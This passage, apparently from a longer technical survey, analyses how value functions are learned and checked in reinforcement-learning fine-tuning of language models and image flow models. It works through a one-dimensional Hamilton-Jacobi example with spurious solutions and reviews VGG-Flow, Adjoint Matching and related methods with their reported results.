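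*TPPO* (2026) describes a way to test PPO's value network on partial answers. The test stops an answer at fixed fractions of its length, samples several continuations from each point and averages their scores. A TBRM model could fail this test even with an optimal policy, because its loss does not constrain the intermediate values.

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate value network alongside a 4-billion-parameter mathematics model, using regression on final outcomes without a Bellman residual. Across nine checkpoints, the share of random pairs in which the network ranked a correct answer above a wrong one rose from 91% to 97%. When both answers were to the same problem, it rose from 77% to 84%. But the network's outputs were not reliable probabilities. The cut-off that best separated correct from wrong answers ranged from 0.46 to 1.08 between checkpoints.

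The network also gave longer answers lower values, even among answers to the same problem with the same outcome. When Li and colleagues used its raw output as the reward, the language model stopped reasoning. They avoided this by correcting for length and converting the reward to 0 or 1. TBRM constrains the values of partial answers less than this regression does, so good rankings from a TBRM model would not show that its values are accurate probabilities either.

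Values predicted at the prompt can be much better calibrated. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compared predicted values with success rates for models that decide when to use a tool. Without preparatory training, the value network at first predicted about 0.5 for every question, and the average gap was 0.24. With preparatory training on curated data, the gap fell to 0.04 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.06 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

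The size of the value network's remaining error matters when its values are used to assign credit within an answer. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) proves that one such method keeps two actions in the right order, on average, if their true success probabilities differ by more than a threshold set by that error. Two similar next steps may differ by less than the threshold, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

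A value network can also lower its estimate at the wrong step. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that PPO's values on mathematics problems fell when a contradiction became apparent, not at the earlier step that contained the mistake. The paper attributes this to training the network to predict whether the final answer is correct, rather than the current step. But a mistake that the model will not correct immediately lowers the chance of a correct final answer, so an accurate value would still fall at the mistake. Sampling continuations from just before and just after the mistake would show whether the model usually recovers or the network's value is wrong.

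## Guiding a flow in one dimension: a false reward with zero residual

Unlike text, a half-finished image has a continuous state, so a value function that guides an image generator can have false kinks. The results below are calculations for a model with one state variable, which is small enough to solve by hand, not observations of a trained network.

A sample at position $x$ at time $t$ moves with velocity $u$ until time 1, when it earns a reward $r$. The base velocity is zero, so an unguided sample stays where it is. The cost is

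$$\int_t^1\frac{\lambda}{2}u^2\,ds-r(x(1)),$$

which is the objective of *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* with the base velocity removed. A larger $\lambda$ makes moving more expensive, the reverse of its role in Huang and colleagues' version of the problem. The best velocity is $u=-V_x/\lambda$, where subscripts denote derivatives, and the HJB equation becomes

$$V_t=\frac{V_x^2}{2\lambda},\qquad V(x,1)=-r(x).$$

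### A smooth reward with a kinked value function

Suppose the sample has to end at $y$. Its average velocity is then fixed, and because the cost grows with the square of the velocity, a constant velocity is cheapest. The trip costs $\lambda(y-x)^2/2(1-t)$. Choosing the best endpoint gives the Hopf-Lax formula:

$$V(x,t)=\min_y\Big\{\frac{\lambda(y-x)^2}{2(1-t)}-r(y)\Big\}.$$

Hoang (2013) notes in *Hopf-Lax formula and generalized characteristics* that a formula of this kind gives the unique viscosity solution. *Min-max representations of viscosity solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2014) states the condition that the final cost is uniformly continuous. The reward used next violates this condition far from the centre, but flattening it there would not change the values below.

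Let $r(y)=-(y^2-1)^2$ and $\lambda=1$. The reward is smooth, with its maximum of 0 at $y=1$ and $y=-1$. For a sample at $x=0$ at time 0, the formula minimises $\tfrac12y^2+(y^2-1)^2$. The minimum is at $y^2=\tfrac34$, so

$$V(0,0)=\tfrac38+\tfrac1{16}=0.4375,$$

and the endpoints $0.866$ and $-0.866$ are equally good. A sample just to the right of the centre should move right at speed 0.866, while one just to the left should move left at the same speed. The value function therefore has a peak at $x=0$, although nothing in the problem has a corner.

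The peak exists only before $t=0.75$. With less than a quarter of the time left, the penalty for moving a sample from the centre to either side exceeds the reward gained. Leaving it in place is then optimal, and the value function is smooth at the centre.

The formula also limits how much the value function can curve upwards. For each endpoint $y$, the expression in braces is a parabola in $x$ with curvature $\lambda/(1-t)$, and the minimum of these parabolas cannot curve upwards more than that. Before the final time, the value function can therefore have sharp peaks but no sharp valleys, even if the final cost has one. *On Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations in the Wasserstein space* (2025) notes that this holds generally for strictly convex Hamiltonians. The curvature limit gives the semiconcavity test a threshold that does not depend on the reward, whereas in the pursuit game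 the threshold came from the known solution. A base velocity that varies with position would change the limit.

### A reward that does not exist

Now let the reward be zero everywhere and $\lambda=\tfrac12$. The best plan is to do nothing, and the true value function is $V=0$. The equation is $V_t=V_x^2$, and it has another almost-everywhere solution:

$$\tilde V(x,t)=\begin{cases}|x|-(1-t)&\text{if }|x|\le 1-t,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

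Inside the wedge $|x|<1-t$, the slope is $1$ or $-1$ and the time derivative is $1$, so both sides of the equation equal $1$. Outside the wedge, both sides are $0$. The wedge shrinks to a point at $t=1$, so $\tilde V$ also has the correct final values.

The steering rule gives a velocity of $-2$ to the right of the centre and $2$ to the left. A sample at $x=0.5$ reaches the centre at $t=0.25$ and stays there. The cost of moving at speed 2 is $\tfrac14\times2^2=1$ per unit of time, so the cost of the trip is 0.25, but the predicted cost, $\tilde V(0.5,0)$, is $-0.5$.

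| Plan from $x=0.5$ | Total cost |
|---|---:|
| Promised by $\tilde V$ | −0.50 |
| Incurred by following $\tilde V$ | 0.25 |
| Doing nothing (the optimum) | 0 |

If the starting points come from a standard normal distribution, 68% of them lie between $-1$ and $1$, and guidance moves all of these to the same point. This mode collapse happens even though there is no reward to cause it. Averaged over all starting points, $\tilde V$ predicts a reward of 0.37, but following it yields $-0.16$.

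The function $\tilde V$ is the correct value function for a different problem, in which staying at $x=0$ gives a reward of 1 per unit of time. The ordinary residual misses this false reward because it occurs only at a single point. As Jimenez and colleagues found in the pursuit game, the false values can only underestimate costs, which here means they can only overestimate rewards.

Nothing in the equation limits the size of the false promise. For any location $a$ and any slope $p>0$,

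$$\min\big(0,\;p|x-a|-p^2(1-t)\big)$$

is also an almost-everywhere solution with the correct final values. With $p=10$, it promises a reward of 100 at $x=a$, although the reward model returns 0 everywhere.

### Value residuals and gradient residuals

Suppose a smooth network rounds the valley over a width $w$, as on the exit problem, so that $V_x=2x/w$ inside the strip, while $V_t$ stays at 1. The integrated squared residual at one time is

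$$\int_{-w/2}^{w/2}\Big(1-\frac{4x^2}{w^2}\Big)^2dx=\frac{8w}{15}.$$

The two outer edges of the wedge add only $w/30$ each. Sharpening the kinks therefore lowers the loss without correcting the values.

Some methods train a network to output the gradient $g=V_x$ directly, since guidance needs nothing else. Differentiating the HJB equation gives

$$g_t=\frac{g\,g_x}{\lambda}.$$

In the rounded valley, $g_t=0$, $g=2x/w$ and $g_x=2/w$. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the residual is $-8x/w^2$ and its square integrates to $16/(3w)$, so sharpening the valley now raises the loss.

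The gradient residual penalises correct peaks in the same way. The table compares the false valley with the double-well reward's correct peak at $x=0$, where the slope changes from $0.866$ to $-0.866$. Each entry is an integrated squared residual at time 0.

| Width $w$ | False valley, value | False valley, gradient | Correct peak, value | Correct peak, gradient |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 53 | 0.0075 | 7.5 |
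| 0.01 | 0.0053 | 533 | 0.00075 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 0.00053 | 5,333 | 0.000075 | 750 |

The gradient loss helps when the reward is zero, because flattening the false valley lowers the loss. But with the double-well reward, it pushes the network to blur a peak that should be sharp.

With time reversed, the gradient equation is Burgers' equation without viscosity, a conservation law, and its jumps are shocks. *wPINNs* (De Ryck, Mishra and Molinaro, 2022) describes the same difficulty for conservation laws in general. The pointwise residual of a smoothed shock grows without bound as the shock's width goes to zero, even when the shock is correct. *Weak and entropy physics-informed neural networks for conservation laws* (Oubarka, Kissami and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary PINNs therefore smear shocks out or get their speed wrong.

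Oubarka and colleagues replace the pointwise residual with a balance over small boxes in space and time. The change in the total of $g$ inside a box must equal the net flow through its sides, which makes sense even if $g$ jumps. But the false valley meets this condition exactly, because the flow, $g^2/2\lambda$, is the same for $g=-1$ and $g=1$. In their terms, the valley is an *expansion shock*, a nonphysical solution that satisfies the balance.

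Their loss therefore includes an *entropy condition* as well. In its simplest form here, with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $\tau=1-t$ for the remaining time, it requires

$$\partial_\tau|g|+\partial_x\big(\operatorname{sign}(g)\,g^2\big)\le0$$

when integrated over any box. Across the false valley, the quantity in parentheses jumps from $-1$ to $1$. A box that contains the valley for 0.1 units of time therefore violates the condition by 0.2, however narrow the rounded strip is. A peak with the same slopes gives $-0.2$, which is allowed. This is what a residual for guidance ought to do, but uniqueness is guaranteed only for a single conserved quantity. With several state variables, the gradient has several components, and Oubarka and colleagues note that an entropy inequality does not generally single out one solution for such systems.

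### Where guided samples go

Guidance moves samples into valleys and away from peaks. In the rounded false valley, the velocity is $-4x/w$, which draws every nearby sample towards the centre. Near the rounded correct peak, the velocity is $1.73x/w$, which pushes samples out. With $w=0.1$, a sample starting at $x=0.01$ leaves the strip after about 0.09 units of time, so slightly rounding a correct peak does limited harm.

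Theory supports this picture for related problems in which the process ends when it reaches a target. *Optimality conditions and local regularity of the value function* (2017) shows that the value function is differentiable at a point exactly when only one optimal path starts there. *On the structure of the value function of optimal exit time problems* (2024) finds that, under additional conditions, the value function is differentiable along an optimal path except at the path's two ends. An optimal path can therefore start at a kink in the true value function but doesn't meet one between its ends.

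How well the residual detects the false valley depends on where it is evaluated. If the points come from the starting distribution and $w=0.001$, only about 0.04% fall in the valley's strip, and the mean squared value residual is about 0.0002. If they come from paths that follow $\tilde V$, about 53% lie at the bottom of the valley, where the residual is 1, so the mean squared residual rises to about 0.5, roughly 2,500 times as much. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* samples points along the current model's paths, which in principle makes false valleys much easier to detect.

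The gradient residual benefits less. It is $-8x/w^2$, which is zero at the bottom of the valley, where the samples come to rest. It is large only while a sample crosses from the edge of the strip to its centre. For $w=0.001$, most of this contribution comes within about 0.0003 units of time, so a few evaluation times per path would usually miss it.

Coarse time steps are another obstacle. With 20 steps and a speed of 2, a sample moves 0.1 per step. It typically jumps back and forth across a strip of width 0.001, seldom landing inside, instead of settling at the centre. Its motion also keeps adding to the cost, which from $x=0.55$, for example, rises from 0.275 to about 1. A designer could look for velocities that reverse at every step, which would reveal the valley even when the sampled residual did not.

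### Adding noise

With random shocks of size $\sigma$, the motion becomes $dx=u\,dt+\sigma\,dB$, and the equation gains a curvature term:

$$V_t+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}V_{xx}-\frac{V_x^2}{2\lambda}=0.$$

The Cole-Hopf transform, which also gave the exact solution of the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, removes the nonlinearity. Let $V=-\varepsilon\log\psi$ for some constant $\varepsilon$. Substituting and multiplying by $-\psi/\varepsilon$ gives

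$$\psi_t+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\psi_{xx}+\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\lambda}-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big)\frac{\psi_x^2}{\psi}=0.$$

The last term vanishes if $\varepsilon=\lambda\sigma^2$. What remains is the heat equation running backwards from $\psi(x,1)=e^{r(x)/\lambda\sigma^2}$. Its solution is the average of the final values over the places an unguided sample could reach:

$$V(x,t)=-\lambda\sigma^2\log\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\,r(x+\sigma\sqrt{1-t}\,Z)/\lambda\sigma^2}\Big],$$

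where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Kappen (2008), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, derives a more general version, with arbitrary base dynamics and running costs that depend on the state. In several dimensions, it requires noise and control to act in the same directions, with control cheaper where the noise is stronger.

Averaging over a normal distribution smooths out every corner, so $\psi$ is smooth and positive before the final time, which makes $V$ smooth too. With zero reward, the average is 1 and $V=0$, as it should be. As the noise goes to zero, the most favourable endpoint dominates the average, and the formula becomes the Hopf-Lax formula.

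For the double-well reward with $\lambda=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the value at the centre rises from 0.4375 to 0.453. The velocity now passes smoothly through zero there instead of jumping. Near the centre it is approximately $0.866\tanh(8.66x)$, so it approaches its full size about 0.2 from the centre.

Noise can also change which decision is best. In Kappen's example, a particle has to pass through one of two narrow slits at $x=1$ and $x=-1$. With time $T$ left to reach them, the best velocity is

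$$u=\frac1T\Big(\tanh\frac{x}{\sigma^2T}-x\Big).$$

While $\sigma^2T$ exceeds 1, this steers the particle towards the middle. Steering towards one slit early would waste effort, because the noise may still carry the particle to the other. Without noise, the best velocity points towards the nearer slit from the start.

A real base model already contains such transitions. *Score Shocks* (Sarkar, 2026) shows that the score of a diffusion model has a similar tanh-shaped layer at the boundary between two groups of images. Score errors grow across this layer by a factor of e raised to about half the signal-to-noise ratio. A rapid change in the guided velocity is therefore not enough to diagnose a false value function, and the direction of the curvature still matters.

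### How cheap a false valley remains

The curvature term penalises a sharp false valley, but with little noise the valley can still be cheap. Let $g$ be the slope, rising from $-1$ to $1$ across the valley, with $V_t=1$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$ as before. The residual is

$$(1-g^2)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}g_x.$$

Both terms are positive in a valley, so they cannot cancel. Since $(a+b)^2\ge4ab$, the integrated squared residual is at least

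$$2\sigma^2\int_{-1}^{1}(1-g^2)\,dg=\frac{8\sigma^2}{3}.$$

The valley with $g=\tanh(2x/\sigma^2)$ reaches this minimum, and making it sharper or wider raises the loss. At a peak, $g_x$ is negative and the two terms can cancel exactly, so $g=-\tanh(2x/\sigma^2)$ has zero loss. With noise, the residual loss therefore favors peaks, which it does not do in the deterministic problem.

This preference weakens as the noise decreases. On an interval of length 4, the smallest mean squared residual of a false valley is 0.67 for $\sigma=1$, 0.0067 for $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.000067 for $\sigma=0.01$. The last figure is within the range of median losses of the folded networks in the pursuit game. The pursuit game is a different problem, but the comparison suggests that ordinary training could leave such a valley in place.

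Noise makes the gradient residual much more useful. The squared residual integrates to $8.5/\sigma^2$ for the tanh-shaped valley, or about 850 when $\sigma=0.1$, and the residual is exactly zero for the tanh-shaped peak. The loss no longer penalizes correct peaks, provided the network can resolve a layer about $\sigma^2$ wide and the sampled points fall inside it.

### Choosing between deterministic and noisy guidance

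Noise also affects which distribution of samples guidance aims for. A common target is the *tilted distribution*, proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)}$, which gives more weight to samples with higher rewards. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, show that optimal control does not generally produce it. Control starts after the generator has drawn its starting noise $x_0$, so it cannot make promising starting points more common. The resulting joint distribution of start and end is

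$$p^*(x_0,x_1)=p_{\text{base}}(x_0,x_1)\,e^{\,r(x_1)+V(x_0,0)}.$$

The extra term $V(x_0,0)$ is the *initial value function bias*. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) points out that this bias is largest when the start and end are strongly linked, as in flow models, where the start determines the end.

The one-dimensional model shows a related effect without noise, where deterministic guidance can remove too much variety even with a correct value function. Let the starting points be standard normal and $\lambda=1$. For the reward $r(y)=y$, deterministic guidance moves every sample by 1, which gives exactly the tilted distribution. For $r(y)=-y^2/2$, it moves each sample halfway to zero, so the variance falls to 0.25, while the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.5.

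Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias with a *memoryless* noise schedule. The noise starts strong enough that the finished sample keeps no information about $x_0$, then fades to zero by the end. Training has to use this schedule, but the fine-tuned model can generate samples without noise.

Their formulation multiplies the control by $\sigma$, so moving a sample incurs a larger control penalty as the noise falls, and $\lambda\sigma^2$ stays at 1. In the one-dimensional model, a kink with slopes $p$ and $-p$ then keeps a width of about $1/p$ however small the noise is, so reducing the noise does not make the residual loss of a false valley small again. The danger arises when the noise is small relative to the control penalty, as happens when $\lambda$ is fixed and $\sigma$ goes to zero.

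*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses deterministic control, because it avoids the very large early noise and converges much faster. The tradeoff is that it misses the exact tilted distribution.

Both methods compute the reward's gradient at the finished sample, carry it back along the path, and train the velocity to match the result. Neither trains a value network on a residual. With zero base velocity, the gradient doesn't change on the way back, so the target velocity is $r'(x_1)/\lambda$. If the reward is zero everywhere, the target is also zero, and the target from a single path would be enough to rule out the false valley.

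Without noise, however, the best path must match this target, but other paths can match it too. In the double-well problem, a sample starting at $x=0.1$ can go to $0.882$ at a total cost of 0.36 or to $-0.849$ at a total cost of 0.53. Both paths match their targets exactly, so a model that sends the sample to the worse endpoint would receive no correction from that path.

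## Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 with a learned value gradient

*Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* applies the control problem of the one-dimensional model to Stable Diffusion 3, a flow model that turns text prompts into images. Its method, VGG-Flow, trains a network on a residual of the HJB equation and fine-tunes the image generator to follow that network. Rewards rose, and the images usually stayed more varied than those from competing methods. However, later tests suggest that the part of the network trained on the equation contributed almost nothing.

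### How VGG-Flow works

The fine-tuned velocity is $v=v_{\text{base}}+\tilde v$, where $\tilde v$ is the learned change. As in the one-dimensional model, the cost is a control penalty weighted by $\lambda$ minus the reward of the finished image, and the best $\tilde v$ is $-\nabla V/\lambda$. Training should minimise the cost averaged over the starting noise.

VGG-Flow never learns $V$ itself. It trains a network $g$ to output the gradient $\nabla V$ directly, because earlier work on diffusion and energy-based models found gradients easier to learn. Differentiating the HJB equation gives

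$$\partial_tg+(\nabla g)\Big(v_{\text{base}}-\frac{g}{\lambda}\Big)+(\nabla v_{\text{base}})^{\top}g=0,\qquad g(x,1)=-\nabla r(x).$$

The first two terms together are the rate at which $g$ changes along a guided path. The last term accounts for how the base flow stretches or shrinks a small displacement between the current point and the finished image. Deterministic Adjoint Matching solves this same equation backwards along each sampled path, whereas VGG-Flow penalises violations of it.

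Each update has three steps:

1. Generate images with the current model in 20 steps and keep five points from each path.
2. Update $g$ to reduce the mean squared residual at these points (the *consistency loss*) plus 10,000 times the squared error in the final condition (the *boundary loss*).
3. Update the generator so that $\tilde v$ moves closer to $-g/\lambda$.

Learning $g$ from nothing would take too long, so the network starts from a guess. At any time $t$, one large step along the current velocity gives a rough prediction of the finished image, $\hat x_1=x_t+(1-t)\,v(x_t,t)$. The network's output is

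$$g(x_t,t)=-t^2\,\nabla r(\hat x_1)+\nu(x_t,t),$$

where $\nu$ is a learned correction that starts close to zero. The generator therefore receives useful guidance from the first update, before $\nu$ has learned anything.

With this design, the prediction at $t=1$ is the finished image, so the guess already meets the final condition and the boundary loss reduces to $\|\nu(x_1,1)\|^2$. This term can only push the correction towards zero, so only the consistency loss can push it away from zero at earlier times.

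The correction may have to be larger than the guess. Suppose the base velocity is zero and guidance is too weak to move samples far. Then $V$ is $-r(x)$ at all times, and $g$ should be $-\nabla r(x)$. At $t=0.5$ the guess is only a quarter of that, so the correction has to be three times as large as the guess.

### Results on three reward models

The paper used three reward models trained on human ratings or preferences: Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore. Every method ran for 400 updates with three random seeds. The paper measured diversity as the variance of image features within a batch of 16 images. It measured distance from the base model by computing a separate FID score for each prompt, which compares the feature distributions of two sets of images.

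The main competitors were Adjoint Matching, ReFL and DRaFT. ReFL adjusts the generator to raise the reward of a one-step prediction made late in sampling. DRaFT differentiates the finished image's reward back through the last few sampling steps. Each cell gives reward / diversity (in hundredths) / distance:

| Method | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 5.99 / 23.1 / 212 | 0.280 / 22.4 / 558 | 21.81 / 27.8 / 589 |
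| ReFL | 10.00 / 5.6 / 1338 | 0.387 / 14.1 / 1195 | 23.19 / 17.7 / 997 |
| DRaFT | 9.54 / 7.8 / 1518 | 0.376 / 15.1 / 1177 | 23.00 / 19.0 / 968 |
| Adjoint Matching | 6.87 / 22.3 / 465 | 0.359 / 14.1 / 1246 | 22.78 / 19.7 / 1033 |
| VGG-Flow, adjoint version | 7.52 / 11.2 / 1170 | 0.357 / 15.4 / 1195 | 22.10 / 16.8 / 1148 |
| VGG-Flow | 8.24 / 22.1 / 375 | 0.386 / 18.4 / 1161 | 23.21 / 20.9 / 1058 |

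VGG-Flow's best result was on Aesthetic Score, where it raised the reward by 2.25 points and lost almost no diversity. ReFL and DRaFT scored higher but lost about 76% and 66% of the base model's diversity, and scores that high usually mean that a model has forgotten what it learned in pretraining. On HPSv2 and PickScore, VGG-Flow matched ReFL's reward with more diversity, though ReFL and DRaFT both stayed closer to the base model on PickScore.

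Results after a fixed number of updates partly reflect how quickly each method changes the model, so the paper also compares methods at equal reward, where VGG-Flow again kept more diversity. The comparison with Adjoint Matching is less clear because its reward weight was 10 to 100 times lower than VGG-Flow's and its learning rate was a fifth as high. The weights are not directly comparable, since the two methods solve different control problems, but Adjoint Matching may have been at an earlier stage of fine-tuning.

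The adjoint version is the paper's closest test of the learned gradient. It replaces $g$ with a gradient computed backwards along each path. It did worse than VGG-Flow on every reward model, but it also lacks the one-step guess and its $t^2$ weighting, and it used a learning rate five to ten times lower. On PickScore, its reward varied so much between seeds that at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

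None of the paper's ablations removes the correction. One changes the weight on the guess from $t^2$ to $t$, which made the reward rise faster but left the trade-offs with diversity and distance almost unchanged. The paper takes this as a sign that the parametrisation matters little. A correction close to zero would also explain the result, because the new weight doubles the guidance at $t=0.5$ and the correction would not offset the increase. In the other ablations, a larger reward weight raised the reward faster but worsened its trade-off with distance, and keeping more points from each path made no significant difference.

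The paper acknowledges that its settings favour speed and so carry a higher risk of mode collapse. It also warns that the consistency loss is biased because, to save memory, the method replaces derivatives of $g$ with finite differences and blocks second-order gradients. As published, the loss also counts the second term of the equation twice, because the formula for the time derivative follows the sample along its path and so already includes that term. If the code follows the formulas, a network with zero consistency loss would solve a different equation.

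### Why the one-step guess is wrong early in sampling

Early in sampling, an image is mostly noise and could still become many different pictures. The one-step prediction is roughly their average, which looks blurry, and its reward generally differs from the average of their rewards.

A model with one state variable shows the size of the error. Suppose the only finished images are $1$ and $-1$, equally likely, and the reward is $r(y)=-(y^2-1)^2$, which is 0 for both. A flow model with straight interpolation between noise and data then predicts

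$$\hat x_1=\tanh\frac{t\,x_t}{(1-t)^2}.$$

At $t=0.3$ and $x_t=0.3$, the prediction is 0.18, where the reward is $-0.94$ and its gradient is 0.70. Without guidance, this sample and every other sample that starts to the right of zero end at exactly 1, so the true value function is flat there and the correct guidance is zero. At $t=0.9$ and $x_t=0.9$, the prediction is almost exactly 1 and the error disappears.

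In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee and colleagues measured this bias in a two-dimensional problem with a known value gradient. When noise dominated, a one-step gradient estimate was badly biased. An estimate that used only the rewards of finished samples did not have this bias but needed many more samples to be accurate.

Weighting the guess by $t^2$ hides the problem by weakening early guidance, with a weight of 0.09 at $t=0.3$. This works when the reward depends mostly on colour and texture, which the model determines in later steps. It works less well when the reward depends on which objects appear and where, because early steps largely decide the layout. Lee and colleagues argue that earlier experiments concealed this weakness by using rewards or prompts that mainly tested visual appeal.

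They therefore tested a variant of VGG-Flow on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with HPSv2.1 as the reward and prompts from GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions. The variant uses the reward gradient at the finished image and gives early steps more weight. Averaged over three seeds, its reward rose considerably faster than the original's. Changing only the step weighting helped much less, so the source of the gradient mattered. The variant still does not compute the true value gradient, because it applies the finished image's gradient to earlier states without carrying it back through the flow.

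### Training without the learned correction

Lee and colleagues unify VGG-Flow, ReFL, DRaFT, Adjoint Matching and several policy gradient methods under a single regression. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the value gradient, how much weight they give to each time step and how tightly they limit each update. In this framework, VGG-Flow's correction $\nu$ is an optional addition to the one-step estimate. If the correction were exact, it would remove the estimate's bias.

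The same addition appears in Residual $\nabla$-DB, an earlier method for diffusion models from *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024). GFlowNets are generators trained to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. They use a balance condition between neighbouring states. Residual $\nabla$-DB trains on the gradient of that condition while keeping the model close to the base model.

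Lee and colleagues ran the original code of both methods with Aesthetic Score as the reward. In both, the learned correction was negligible compared with the reward gradient at every stage of generation. When they trained both methods without the correction, training took less time, and the trade-offs between reward, diversity and distance from the base model were about as good, averaged over three seeds. For VGG-Flow, the plotted comparisons come from different runs because some checkpoints were missing.

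They also tested other components, but only on Residual $\nabla$-DB. Its *backward loss*, which trains on the balance condition in the opposite direction, destabilised training whenever its weight was large enough to have an effect. Reusing images from earlier updates did not help. These results are not evidence about VGG-Flow, which uses neither the backward loss nor reused images.

The evidence on VGG-Flow is less one-sided with HPSv2.1 as the reward. The version with the correction had a slightly better trade-off between reward and drift from the base model, but it needed about twice as much memory and considerably more time. Lee and colleagues consider the gain too small to justify the extra memory and time, and note that VGG-Flow's results varied more between seeds than those of any other method they tested. They may be right that the gain isn't worth it, but it still suggests that the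 correction had some effect with HPSv2.1, and they measured the correction's size only with Aesthetic Score.

It is unclear why the correction stayed so small. Lee and colleagues say that the network learns mainly from the boundary loss, which pushes its output toward zero at the end of sampling, and that spectral bias extends this zero smoothly to earlier times. But VGG-Flow also has a consistency loss that acts at earlier times. That loss may have been too weak, since the boundary loss had 10,000 times its weight, or the finite differences may have corrupted its training signal. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

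### What the rewards do and do not show

If the correction is negligible, the learned value gradient is $-t^2\nabla r(\hat x_1)$. In the example with zero base velocity, this is a quarter of the correct gradient halfway through sampling. An image model's base velocity is not zero, so the error there is unknown, but nothing suggests that this formula satisfies the value equation. VGG-Flow therefore probably did not solve the equation in the Aesthetic Score runs.

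The reward rose anyway, because following $\nabla r(\hat x_1)$ raises the reward of the predicted image whether or not $g$ is a value gradient. A rising reward is therefore not evidence that the value equation has been solved. Good diversity is not evidence either. A correct solution would give the best possible balance between reward and the control penalty, but weak early guidance could also preserve diversity by leaving the layout of the images unchanged.

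This failure differs from the folded solutions in the pursuit game because the learned part of the network seems to have stayed close to its starting point. Neither paper reports a folded solution in an image model or describes a search for one. The correction is also too small to create much of a false valley, at least at the states that Lee and colleagues measured. A better-trained correction might be more prone to false valleys, although a loss on the gradient does penalise sharp ones when the sampled points fall inside them.

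The consistency loss would be hard to interpret on its own. With Aesthetic Score, $\lambda$ was 0.00002, so a change in velocity of size 1 corresponds to a value gradient of size 0.00002. The squared residual would be on the order of $10^{-10}$ even if the correction were missing entirely. One would have to compare the loss with that of the untrained guess. Even then, the average could be low despite large local violations, because the space has so many dimensions.

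A more direct test would start from partly generated images. For such an image $x_t$, let

$$J(x_t)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\int_t^1\|\tilde v(x_s,s)\|^2\,ds-r(x_1)$$

be the cost of finishing it with the fine-tuned model. VGG-Flow learns only a gradient, so the test has to compare differences in cost. For a small displacement $\delta$, a correct $g$ and a generator that follows it should satisfy

$$g(x_t,t)\cdot\delta\approx\tfrac12\big[J(x_t+\delta)-J(x_t-\delta)\big].$$

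Sampling is deterministic, so computing each cost takes a single run. A run from $t=0.5$ takes ten steps. Testing many images, times and directions would show where the gradient is wrong and by how much.

Passing this test would show that $g$ predicts the effects of small changes under the current model, not that the model follows the best plan. In the double-well problem, a sample could go to the worse of two endpoints and still match its gradient target exactly. Testing larger displacements and alternative controls would help reveal such cases, since any way to finish the same image with a better objective value proves the current plan is not optimal.

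Two further checks need no rewards. The first is to add up $g\cdot dx$ around a small closed loop. A network that outputs a vector may not be the gradient of any function, and a nonzero total shows that it isn't. The second is to look for a sharp rise in the slope $g\cdot u$ along some direction $u$, which is how a false valley would appear.

### Computing the gradient along each path

Adjoint Matching doesn't use a learned value network, so it avoids the risk that such a network stays at its starting guess or finds a false solution, but it requires more computation. Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, identify two main reasons. The method has to generate and store whole paths with added noise, which takes many more steps than deterministic sampling. It then has to carry the reward gradient back along each path, which means differentiating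 through the base network at every step.

Guo and colleagues reduce the second cost in their deterministic version by carrying the gradient back through only the last few steps. They fine-tuned FLUX.2-Klein, an image model with 4 billion parameters, on HPSv2 for 500 updates. Coverage measures how much of the base model's range of images the tuned model still produces:

| Method | HPSv2 reward | Coverage | Seconds per update |
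|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 0.290 | – | – |
| ReFL | 0.466 | 0.047 | 24 |
| DRaFT | 0.458 | 0.080 | 25 |
| Adjoint, last step | 0.413 | 0.376 | 32 |
| Adjoint, last 3 steps | 0.422 | 0.306 | 65 |
| Adjoint, all 20 steps | 0.382 | 0.262 | 346 |

All three adjoint versions in the table use the usual quadratic penalty on changes in velocity. The version that uses all 20 steps follows the control problem most faithfully, but it had the lowest reward of the three and took over ten times as long per update as the one-step version. Guo and colleagues cite errors that accumulate along the path and a reward signal concentrated near the end as reasons for the low reward. They also tried penalties that grow faster with the size of the change. With a sixth-power penalty and only the last step, the reward reached 0.470, higher than ReFL's, but coverage fell to 0.139.

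Shin and colleagues avoid both problems by restating the control problem. They replace the base model's motion with a simple linear one and change the final cost to compensate, so that in theory the optimal generator stays the same. The reward gradient at any earlier time is then the final gradient multiplied by a known number. During training, the method generates an image in only a few deterministic sampling steps, then adds noise to it to obtain the intermediate states. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method converged up to four times as fast as Adjoint Matching, with similar or better scores on most measures.

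Some approximations remain. Noising a finished image gives the right intermediate states only once the model is optimal, and Shin and colleagues do not prove that training reaches that optimum. The new final cost also includes the base model's score for finished images, and their estimate of that score is somewhat biased. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (October 2026) keeps the backward calculation but lets the cost of control vary over time.

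*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) also does not need the reward's gradient, so it works with rewards that cannot be differentiated. The method generates an image, computes its reward and adds noise to the image, as in pretraining. It then trains the model's velocity at the noisy image towards the base model's velocity plus a correction. The correction is the reward multiplied by the difference between the velocity that leads to this image and the model's current velocity, so images with higher rewards pull nearby paths towards them more strongly.

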